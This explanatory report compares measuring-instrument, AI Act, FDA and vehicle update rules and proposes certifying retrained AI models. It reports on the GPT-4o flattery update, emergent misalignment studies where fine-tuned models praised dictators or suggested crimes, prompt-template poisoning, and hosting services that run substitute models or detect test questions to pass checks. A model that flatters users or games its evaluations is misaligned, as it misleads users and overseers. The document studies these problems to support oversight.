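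The amendment doesn't define a significant change in design, so it is unclear whether retraining counts. OIML treats a neural network's weights as part of the network's design. If authorities took the same view, a major retraining run would end the exemption. If they considered only how the network's layers are arranged, a provider could sell an old system with new weights for years, still exempt. The exemption also gives cautious providers a reason not to retrain a model even when it needs retraining.

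### Does the AI Act cover measuring instruments?

Thiel concludes that ordinary meters are not high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists neither the Measuring Instruments Directive nor the directive on non-automatic weighing instruments. Annex III covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but only for AI systems intended as safety components. A water meter that calculates a bill is not a safety component, because it does not protect the water supply.

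Moni and colleagues, including Thiel, put more weight on critical infrastructure. They call the use of AI in utility meters a crucial challenge and connect such meters with Annex III. NMi, a company that certifies instruments, takes a position between the two in *Legal Metrology in the Age of AI Regulation 2024/1689* (2025). It considers most instruments outside the high-risk classes for now but advises the industry to prepare.

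The European Union's 2026 amendment strengthens Thiel's reading. It defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. Because the definition concerns safety, it does not cover billing errors caused by an inaccurate meter.

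In its draft examples, the European Commission similarly treats an AI-based pressure sensor in a drinking water network as a safety component, but not a system that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, such a component counts as high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a member state designates under a separate directive. Since that organisation need not reveal its status, a manufacturer may not know whether its product will count as high-risk. Customers can instead demand compliance in their purchasing conditions.

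Under these rules, a meter that only measures falls outside the high-risk classes, but one that also has a protective function could fall within them. For example, a gas meter might use a neural network to recognise leaks and close a valve. If a critical entity uses the meter to manage the gas supply, the leak detector is probably a high-risk system, although the calculation of gas consumption is not. Thiel recommends separating such functions from the measuring software, so that each part has to meet only the rules that apply to it.

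Other product laws can bring an instrument within the Act. Annex I includes laws on radio equipment, which can apply to smart meters, and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, which can apply to fuel dispensers. The amendment excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, so a meter's radio link is unlikely to make its AI high-risk. But a model that detected petrol vapour and shut down a dispenser might be high-risk if the explosion-protection rules required a third-party assessment.

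Another exception applies when an AI module uses a measurement for one of the purposes in Annex III. Thiel gives the example of police using AI to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. The combined product could then need two certificates, possibly from different notified bodies.

Some learned corrections may not count as AI. Thiel notes that the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude basic data processing, including some uses of regression. A dispenser that fits a straight line to its sensor data could be excluded.

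South Korea's AI law defines "high-impact" AI by its field of use, according to OIML's October 2026 overview, *AI Regulation*. The fields include energy and drinking water, so OIML considers the law relevant to utility meters.

### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. No notified body approves these models before release. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

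The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat retraining by the original provider differently from retraining by another company. If the original provider continues to train a model, the Commission regards the result as part of the same model's life cycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but doesn't have to treat every new set of weights as a new model.

Another company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. The usual estimate for a language model is:

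training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that the model processes, and the result is a number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the original model has 70 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is one third of the original model's training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that fine-tunes all the weights on 2 billion tokens of its own documents uses 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations. It would have to repeat this 2,500 times for the total to reach the threshold. If a company doesn't know the original model's compute, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

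Even when a modification exceeds the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only that modification. For example, the provider can add a description of its own training data to the existing documentation.

The threshold is easy to calculate but is a poor indicator of how the model's behaviour has changed. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, while a much longer one may only improve its Norwegian. The equivalent in metrology would be to decide whether a dispenser needs verification by how long the technician worked on it.

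A fine-tuned model can also become part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The rules on substantial modification then apply to that system, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The system's provider may need information that only the model's developer has, so the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer will provide. This requirement applies even to developers that release general-purpose models under open-source licences, although suppliers of other open-source components are exempt.

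### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave it express authority to do so in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** which changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will reach all devices or differ between locations.
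- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and distribute the update, including the criteria the new version must meet.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes in the plan without a new application if it follows the protocol. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new authorisation if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

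An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides medical staff without specialist training as they move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI software highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. The federal rule for this kind of device requires a protocol for future changes, with test methods, metrics and acceptance criteria.

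Narang and colleagues (2021, JAMA Cardiology) tested the software by having eight nurses without ultrasound experience use it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists found the images good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle in 237 patients (98.8%) and the right ventricle in 222 (92.5%).

These figures show why the acceptance criteria need care. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model, and the true success rate for the right ventricle falls from 92.5% to 90%. If it tests the new version on another 240 patients, the standard error of the difference between the two results is:

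√(0.925 × 0.075 ÷ 240 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 240) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

The 2.5-point fall is smaller than the standard error, so the test could easily miss it. The manufacturer would need about 2,000 patients for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

For many AI devices, the manufacturer could reduce this number by running both versions on the same stored images. That works less well for Caption Guidance, because the software influences how the nurse moves the probe. Old recordings can't show which images the nurse would have obtained with different instructions.

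The FDA's plan resembles the exemption in Article 43(4), but the FDA reviews the protocol before the manufacturer may rely on it. The plan also doesn't require continuous learning, so a company that retrains its model in batches can use it. However, the FDA does not normally examine each new version, so a badly chosen test set in the protocol could let the same fault through in every later release.

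### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for cars and other vehicles. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this type-approval system.

The regulation requires approval of the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. An approval authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's procedures for assessing, documenting and distributing updates, which are called the software update management system. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle can install updates safely. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or enter a safe state.

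For each update, the manufacturer determines whether it affects a system with type approval. Suppose it changes a car's lane-keeping software, which falls under UN Regulation 79 on steering:

1. The manufacturer examines whether the update could alter any characteristic covered by the steering approval.
2. If it could, the manufacturer asks the approval authority to decide whether the approval needs an extension or replacement.
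3. If so, the manufacturer gives the software a new identification number, called R79SWIN for this regulation.
4. The manufacturer records the software versions before and after the update, with data for checking their integrity, in a register that the authority can audit.
5. The vehicle receives the update, and an inspector can read the new number through a standard interface such as the diagnostic port.

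This identification number is less precise than a metrological one, which changes with every new version. An R79SWIN changes only if the update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run different programs. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the individual software versions and the manufacturer's register. Some vehicles do not store the number, so their manufacturers must tell the authority which software versions belong to which approval.

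The process also relies on the manufacturer to recognise when an update matters. This may be difficult when a neural network is retrained, because the car can steer differently even though the program code stays the same. UNECE's *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026) records a discussion at the United Nations forum for vehicle rules in which Sweden's representative said that the forum would eventually need to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI.

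### The four regimes compared

| | Legal metrology | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA change plans | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is approved** | A type of instrument and each software version | The system, including predetermined changes | The device and its change plan | The update process and the vehicle type |
| **Changes without new approval** | Software outside legal control and permitted parameter changes | Predetermined changes, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Changes that follow the plan, and minor changes | Updates that do not affect type-approved characteristics |
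| **Who checks** | A notified body before approval, and authorities in service | Often the provider, sometimes a notified body | The FDA checks the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change | An authority audits the process, and the manufacturer assesses each update |
| **What is logged** | Updates and parameter changes, usually in the instrument | Events during use, plus changes in the provider's documentation | Tests and versions, in the manufacturer's records | Software versions and integrity data, in the manufacturer's register |
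| **Checks from outside** | Yes, by reading the identification and measuring a known quantity | No routine check, but authorities can demand documents and access | No routine independent test of each updated device | Yes for the identification, but only partly for the vehicle's behaviour |

In metrology, even a traced update needs a notified body to assess the new version. The FDA's plan removes that step, which makes it much better suited to a model that its manufacturer retrains every month. But the manufacturer then has to rely on its own tests to find faults that an independent examiner might have found.

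Metrology offers the strongest check after release because a test delivery checks the instrument's measurement directly. An inspector who reads a car's software identification number can tell which approval the software belongs to, but not whether the latest update made the steering worse.

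## Applying identification, logging and update rules to a retrained model

For example, a group of hospitals might use a language model with 70 billion weights to sort letters from family doctors referring patients to specialists. The model reads each letter and gives it an urgency score between 0 and 1. Letters that score 0.30 or more go to the urgent queue, and the rest to the routine queue. The developer retrains the model every quarter on recent letters, so the hospitals use four versions a year.

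The following six steps for certifying such a model are a proposal based on the rules of OIML and WELMEC, not an existing legal procedure. An independent certifier acts as the notified body, the developer as the manufacturer, and each hospital as the instrument's user.

### Step 1: Define the certified item

Retraining is the most obvious way to change a model, but other changes can also send a letter to a different queue:

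| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model | Scores shift in ways that only tests reveal |
| Preprocessing | The software reads two pages of a letter instead of four | The model never receives a symptom described on page three |
| Prompt | The definition of "urgent" changes from two weeks to 48 hours | Suspected cancers go to the routine queue |
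| Decision threshold | The threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40 | Letters that score 0.35 become routine |
| Numerical precision | A server stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Scores near the threshold may end up on the other side |
| Filters | A new filter blocks text about self-harm | A psychiatric referral never reaches the model |

The certified item should include all six parts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving which model produced a response, defines a model's identity similarly. Its definition covers the weights as the provider runs them, their number format, the preprocessing, the prompt templates, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word.

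Developers often publish weights in 16 bits, and others then round them to about 4 bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding, known as quantization, produces a new file that a signature on the original weights does not cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. The certifier can avoid this problem by testing and hashing the files that the hospitals will run.

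### Step 2: Hash and sign it

The developer hashes every file in the item, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a standard format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle among the model-sharing sites that have adopted the format.

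Signing only a model's weights leaves its prompt templates unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates, which developers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release, and checking the signature whenever the model runs, prevents the attack.

Once a release has passed its tests, the certifier should also sign the same manifest, because the developer's signature does not show that the certifier approved the release. The hospitals' servers should refuse any item that does not have both signatures. As with dispensers, an attacker could substitute an older version with a valid signature, a risk that Kliukovkin (2026) describes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. The certifier could publish a signed and dated list of the versions currently allowed, for the servers to fetch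 daily.

Hashing a model file adds little time if the server does it during the download. Kliukovkin tested files of 140 GB, the size of 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as they arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

A check at download doesn't reveal later tampering, so the server should repeat the check whenever it loads the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) makes this faster by calculating the hashes on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In the paper's tests, this was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so if a developer says retraining changed only the last ten layers, the certifier can confirm that the others are unchanged.

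### Step 3: State the claim and its error limit

The certificate needs a claim with fixed limits, which serve the same purpose as a maximum permissible error. For the referral model, the claim could have two parts:

- The model sends fewer than 0.1% of urgent referrals to the routine queue.
- The model sends at least 95% of all referrals to the right queue.

The second limit is needed because a model that marked every letter as urgent would meet the first. A panel of specialists establishes the right answers by classifying the test letters without seeing the model's scores.

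To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the certifier can use the same calculation as for a sample of electricity meters. A model exactly at the limit may have at most a 5% chance of sorting all n urgent cases correctly:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 2,995

The model therefore has to sort 2,995 urgent referrals without missing any. If one letter in ten is urgent, the panel must read about 30,000 letters to find that many. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 4,740 urgent cases. The cases must also be independent, so three letters about the same patient should count as one.

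Reusing the same letters every quarter would weaken the test, because the developer could train on the ones the model got wrong. With new letters for each release, the certifier needs 11,980 urgent referrals a year. Letters that arrive after training ends are the safest choice, because they cannot have been in the training data.

Even good models often fail the test. A model that misses 0.05% of urgent referrals, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss no more than about one urgent referral in 58,000. The high failure rate gives developers a reason to keep submitting versions. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but if a developer submits ten such versions, each tested on new cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and record all of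 them.

The developer may not want to hand over its weights, and the certifier will not want to reveal its test letters. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs the test inside secure hardware, which keeps both confidential and ties the result to the exact model. The prototype is slow because it runs the model on ordinary processors, but its developers expect that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

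### Measuring drift against the fixed limit

By comparing each release with the fixed limit of 95%, the certifier can catch a gradual decline that a simpler rule would miss. A developer might suggest passing any release that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the previous one. If each release loses the full half point, accuracy falls from 96% to 92% over eight releases in two years, and every release passes. Under the fixed limit, the third release fails because its accuracy is only 94.5%.

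Half a percentage point is also hard to measure. If the certifier tests two releases on separate sets of 3,000 letters, and both are about 96% accurate, the difference between their results has a standard error of 0.51 percentage points.

The fixed limit also needs a margin for chance. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 95%, a release has to sort about 95.7% of the 3,000 letters correctly.

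### Step 4: Choose a route for each kind of change

Metrology's two update routes could apply to the referral model as follows, with an extra check at the hospital for a verified update:

| Change | Route | What happens before use |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from quarterly retraining | Traced | The certifier tests the release, and all hospitals install it automatically |
| New prompt, filter or numerical precision for all hospitals | Traced | The certifier runs the same tests |
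| New threshold at one hospital | Verified | The certifier also tests the model on that hospital's letters |
| New scanning software at one hospital | Verified | The certifier also tests the model on letters scanned there |
| Use for a new group of patients, such as children | New certification | The certifier sets a new claim and new limits |
| New colours for the waiting list | None | The developer shows that the display cannot affect the sorting |

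Weights that are the same at every hospital resemble type-specific parameters, so one central test can cover them all. A threshold that one hospital sets for itself resembles a calibration factor, so the certifier has to check it at that hospital. Under a predetermined change plan, such as those the FDA authorises, the developer would run the central tests itself. Here the certifier runs them, because the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

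Local verification can find only large faults. A hospital with 50 urgent referrals a week would need more than a year to collect 2,995. With 299 cases and no misses, the certifier can show only that the local miss rate is below 1%.

Some local changes, such as lowering the threshold, need less testing. A lower threshold can only move letters from the routine queue to the urgent one, so it cannot increase the number of missed urgent cases. The certifier has to check only the second limit, because more routine letters may end up in the urgent queue. If the threshold is raised, the certifier has to run the full test.

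Before activating a new release, the hospitals could run it alongside the old one for a week without acting on its scores. If they receive 20,000 letters that week and the versions disagree on 2% of them, specialists need to read only 400 letters to see which version was right. This comparison can find urgent cases that the old version recognised and the new one misses. It can't find cases that both versions get wrong, so the certifier's test is still necessary.

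### Step 5: Log every change and keep the old versions

The log should contain the same entries as a dispenser's audit trail, including failed updates, plus the test results for each release. The hospital should also store each letter's score with the identification of the version that produced it. If a patient with cancer waits four months in the routine queue, investigators can then load that version and run it on the letter again.

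That is possible only if somebody has kept the old version. Each version takes up 140 GB, so with four releases a year, the developer would need 5.6 TB to keep all 40 versions from ten years, the period for which the EU AI Act requires it to keep the technical documentation. One or two central copies are enough, because the hospitals need to log only the hashes. The developer also has to keep the software that runs the model, since old weights may give different scores or fail to load under newer software.

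The previous version of the model should remain installed and ready to run. Returning to it can then be a traced update, which needs no new tests as long as that version is still on the certificate.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI needed such a return in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

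OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly wrong, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The company initially said that several changes, which had each looked useful alone, may have caused the problem together. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

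The withdrawal took several days:

- **Thursday, 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and completed the release the next day.
- **Sunday, 27 April:** The company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect.
- **Monday, 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

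The change to the system prompt altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which is a good reason to include prompts in the certified item. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Under OIML's rule that any change needs a new identification, users could at least have seen that they were talking to a different version.

Keeping the old version worked well, but the release tests did not detect the problem because they did not cover the behaviour that went wrong. A fixed claim would also miss problems in behaviour it does not cover. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even if the other results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

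OpenAI noticed the fault within days because a great many people were using the model and flattery is easy to see. A missed urgent referral is much harder to notice because the letter stays in the routine queue. To find such errors, the hospitals would need specialists to reread a random sample of routine letters after each release. If 0.5% of the letters in that queue were actually urgent, a sample of 598 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

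### Commercial services that run a different model

A hospital might send its letters to a hosting company instead of running the model itself. The company could save money by using a smaller or more heavily quantized model, and the hospital would see only the scores. Studies of commercial language models show that this concern is realistic.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. They gave the original and the commercial service the same prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and counted how many characters matched, position by position, between pairs of answers. From these counts they calculated a distance:

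distance = similarity within the original's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be zero apart from random variation. If the average pair has 60 matching characters within each group but only 50 between the groups, the distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. The researchers then checked whether chance could explain a distance of that size.

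Eleven of the 31 services produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each test cost less than $1. A difference does not prove fraud, because quantization, watermarks or a faulty setting can also cause one.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The resellers' services appeared in 187 research papers, and the team examined three resellers closely. They identified the models by fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of 24 services tested, 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

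This is strong evidence that those services did not reproduce the official model's performance, but weaker evidence of which model they ran, because fingerprints can be wrong. The researchers do not extend their results to the other 14 resellers. Still, a hospital that bought its model from such a reseller could not rely on tests of the official version.

A provider can also make substitution harder to detect by recognising test questions and answering them with the right model, or by mixing answers from two models at random (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for such mixtures that looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any normal setting. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most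 6.9% of the time. An authority that tested 100 honest hospitals could therefore wrongly accuse up to about seven, so it should treat a positive result as a reason to investigate.

### Step 6: Let an outsider check which version is running

The certifier can do better than a statistical test if it holds a copy of the certified item. It could choose 50 letters at random from a hospital's log and run them through its own copy. The scores must already be in the log when the certifier chooses the letters, so that the hosting company cannot treat the test letters differently. If the company had used a cheaper model for 10% of all letters, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those letters. The certifier should compare the scores and not just the queues, because two models often choose the same queue but rarely give exactly the same score. It has to allow for small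 differences, since different processors round numbers differently.

This check covers past letters and depends on an accurate log. Secure hardware can provide evidence about the model that is running now. The certifier sends a random number, as in the remote verification of a measuring instrument. The processor hashes the software it has loaded, and that software hashes the model's files. The processor then signs both hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer built in.

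The overhead is now modest. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that language models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text per second with the protection switched on. In *EnclaveX* (2026), one complete check of a system with the newer H200 took about 1.18 seconds, so a certifier could repeat it every hour.

Producing evidence for each answer adds overhead. *PAL\*M* (2026) measured it at 43–64% for a single prompt, but only 4–11% for a longer session. The referral model reads one letter at a time, so producing one record for a batch of letters would reduce the overhead.

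PAL\*M can also produce evidence about training and fine-tuning. This could help the certifier confirm which letters the developer used for a quarterly retraining and check that none were test cases. For some operations on datasets, measuring each record took about 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a million letters would take roughly 42 minutes.

All these methods require trust in the hardware manufacturer. Song notes that they also depend on the processor's internal software and on its resistance to attacks that extract secrets from physical signals. An attacker who obtained a processor's signing key could produce valid evidence for a model that was not running.

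Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can supply a mathematical proof that it has a calculation consistent with that model. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without the weights.

Producing such proofs is still slow. Song reports that an earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a model takes to read the prompt. FlashProve-Next reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. If the time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a single letter would take more than 14 hours with the referral model, although the time may rise more slowly with random checks.

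At Song's default setting, a provider could also skip almost half of the calculation and still pass the random checks. Lowering the limit on how much can be skipped from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

For the referral model, secure hardware and reruns of logged letters are more practical than proofs. Proofs would be worth using mainly if the developer refused to give the certifier a copy of the weights and the certifier did not trust the hardware manufacturer.

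## Where retrained models break the assumptions of metrology

The tests proposed for the referral model follow the same logic as those for a fuel dispenser. That logic works for the dispenser because a litre has an agreed size, adjusting one part doesn't affect the others, errors change gradually from one flow rate to the next, and the machine measures the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A retrained language model can fail to meet all four conditions, though this matters much more for some uses than for others.

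### Answers without a reference value

An inspector can subtract the reference volume from the volume on a dispenser's display, but can't subtract one queue for letters, such as "routine", from another, such as "urgent". The right queue for a letter is closer to a nominal property, such as a person's blood group, than to a volume. Nominal properties have no size, and OIML's definition of measurement excludes them.

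Counting qualifies as measurement, so the certifier can count how many urgent letters the model misses out of several thousand. But the result describes the model as a whole, not how it handles any single letter. A dispenser that meets its limit is nearly right on each delivery, whereas a model that misses fewer than 0.1% of urgent referrals can still be completely wrong about one patient.

The reference also has to be more reliable than the thing it checks. In an American dispenser inspection, the uncertainty of the reference measure must be less than a third of the tolerance. If the limit is one missed referral in 1,000, the same rule would allow the specialists to misjudge about one urgent letter in 3,000. If they disagreed on 2% of the letters, their judgement would be about 60 times too uncertain. Later events provide a more reliable reference for some letters, because a patient who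 turns out to have cancer needed an urgent appointment whatever the specialists thought. But the certifier might wait months for such results, and by then the developer may have released the next version.

Open-ended answers, such as advice to a worried patient, are even harder to measure, because the result depends on the questions and on the marker. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for harmful behaviour with a standard set of eight questions and with about 3,200 test items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The two tests agreed fairly well on how much the models had changed overall, but they ranked 21% of the pairs of datasets in opposite order. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, although the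 longer test showed a clear increase in discrimination.

Both methods used other language models to mark the answers, and nobody can calibrate such a marker the way a laboratory calibrates a vessel. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that one marker gave only about ten different values when asked for scores from 0 to 100. A test with a pass mark of 30 then mostly counts how often the marker gives one particular score.

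A certifier can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying only narrow, checkable claims, such as what share of urgent referrals the model misses or whether it copies a drug dose correctly from a letter. The certificate would not call the model "safe" or "helpful" in general, just as a fuel dispenser's certificate does not cover the quality of the fuel.

National measurement institutes have begun to work on AI. According to OIML's overview of AI regulation, the British government announced an AI competence centre at NPL in 2026, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates American work on AI evaluation and standards. A task group on AI under the CIPM, the committee that supervises the international system of units, has analysed AI regulation from the perspective of metrology. The overview describes centres, guidelines and coordination, but no reference standard for judging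 what a model writes, as a calibrated vessel is for checking volume.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Adjusting a dispenser's calibration factor does not change how it rounds the price. Software separation likewise relies on a change to one part of the software leaving the other parts unaffected.

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Nadaf reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented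 the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone could not explain it.

Training on wrong medical advice can have the same effect, which makes the problem more relevant to the referral model. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model misaligned outside that field, while training on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a developer is more likely to overlook them.

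Other experiments, including those in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) and *Activation Oracles* (2025), show how much the size of the effect varies:

| Source | Model | Narrow training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Steering* | Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7%, up from 0% |
| *Activation Oracles* | Qwen3-8B | Risky financial advice plus ordinary chat | 18% |
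| *Activation Oracles* | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, five other combinations | Various bad advice plus ordinary chat | Negligible |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2%, up from 0% |

These studies used different questions and markers, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Domingues and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they trained and tested all their models by one procedure. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

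change = (harmful share after − harmful share before) ÷ (1 − harmful share before)

If a model's harmful share rises from 10% to 55%, the change is 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training the models on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no change. The two newest models were the least affected, but for Qwen3.8 this may be because the training method reached only part of its unusual network. Ministral had also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score.

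Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as the first reports suggested. In Nadaf's experiment, the educational version of the insecure code caused at least as many misaligned answers as the original, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. The good advice seemed to repair the model almost at once, but most of this apparent speed disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones.

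All these experiments used deliberately bad data, which an honest developer would not use to retrain the referral model. But harmless data can have side effects too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a small Llama model refused harmful requests substantially less often after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical training had made one family safer and three others less safe. The certifier therefore can't assume that quarterly retraining on referral letters changes only how the model sorts letters.

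### Why weights are hard to separate

Unlike a fuel dispenser, which stores its unit price in its own variable, a language model has no separate group of weights for urgency. The same weights help produce answers on many subjects.

Adapters look like a solution. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. If a layer of the network normally multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the adapter adds a second term:

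output = Wx + BAx

A and B are much smaller tables than W. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, W has about 67 million weights, while an adapter of a common size has 2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288, or less than 1% as many. The certifier can hash the adapter separately, and the hospital can remove the adapter to restore the original model exactly.

Although the adapter is stored as a separate file, it changes the layer's output whenever BAx is not zero, and nothing limits this to referral letters. Domingues and colleagues used adapters for all 104 of their fine-tuned models, so all the harmful changes they measured came from such small files. The certifier therefore has to test the original model and the adapter together.

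A filter outside the model is much closer to a protective interface. It is a separate program with its own identification, and the developer can retrain the model without changing it. For the referral model, a filter that lets through only a number between 0 and 1 would block any harmful sentence from the model, but it would also let through a score of 0.12 that should have been 0.60. Filters are therefore most useful where the permitted outputs are few and simple, and even there the certifier has to test whether the outputs are right.

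Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, may provide an additional warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared these calculations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes became more active before ordinary tests revealed any misalignment, so a certifier with access to the weights could look for it in each release.

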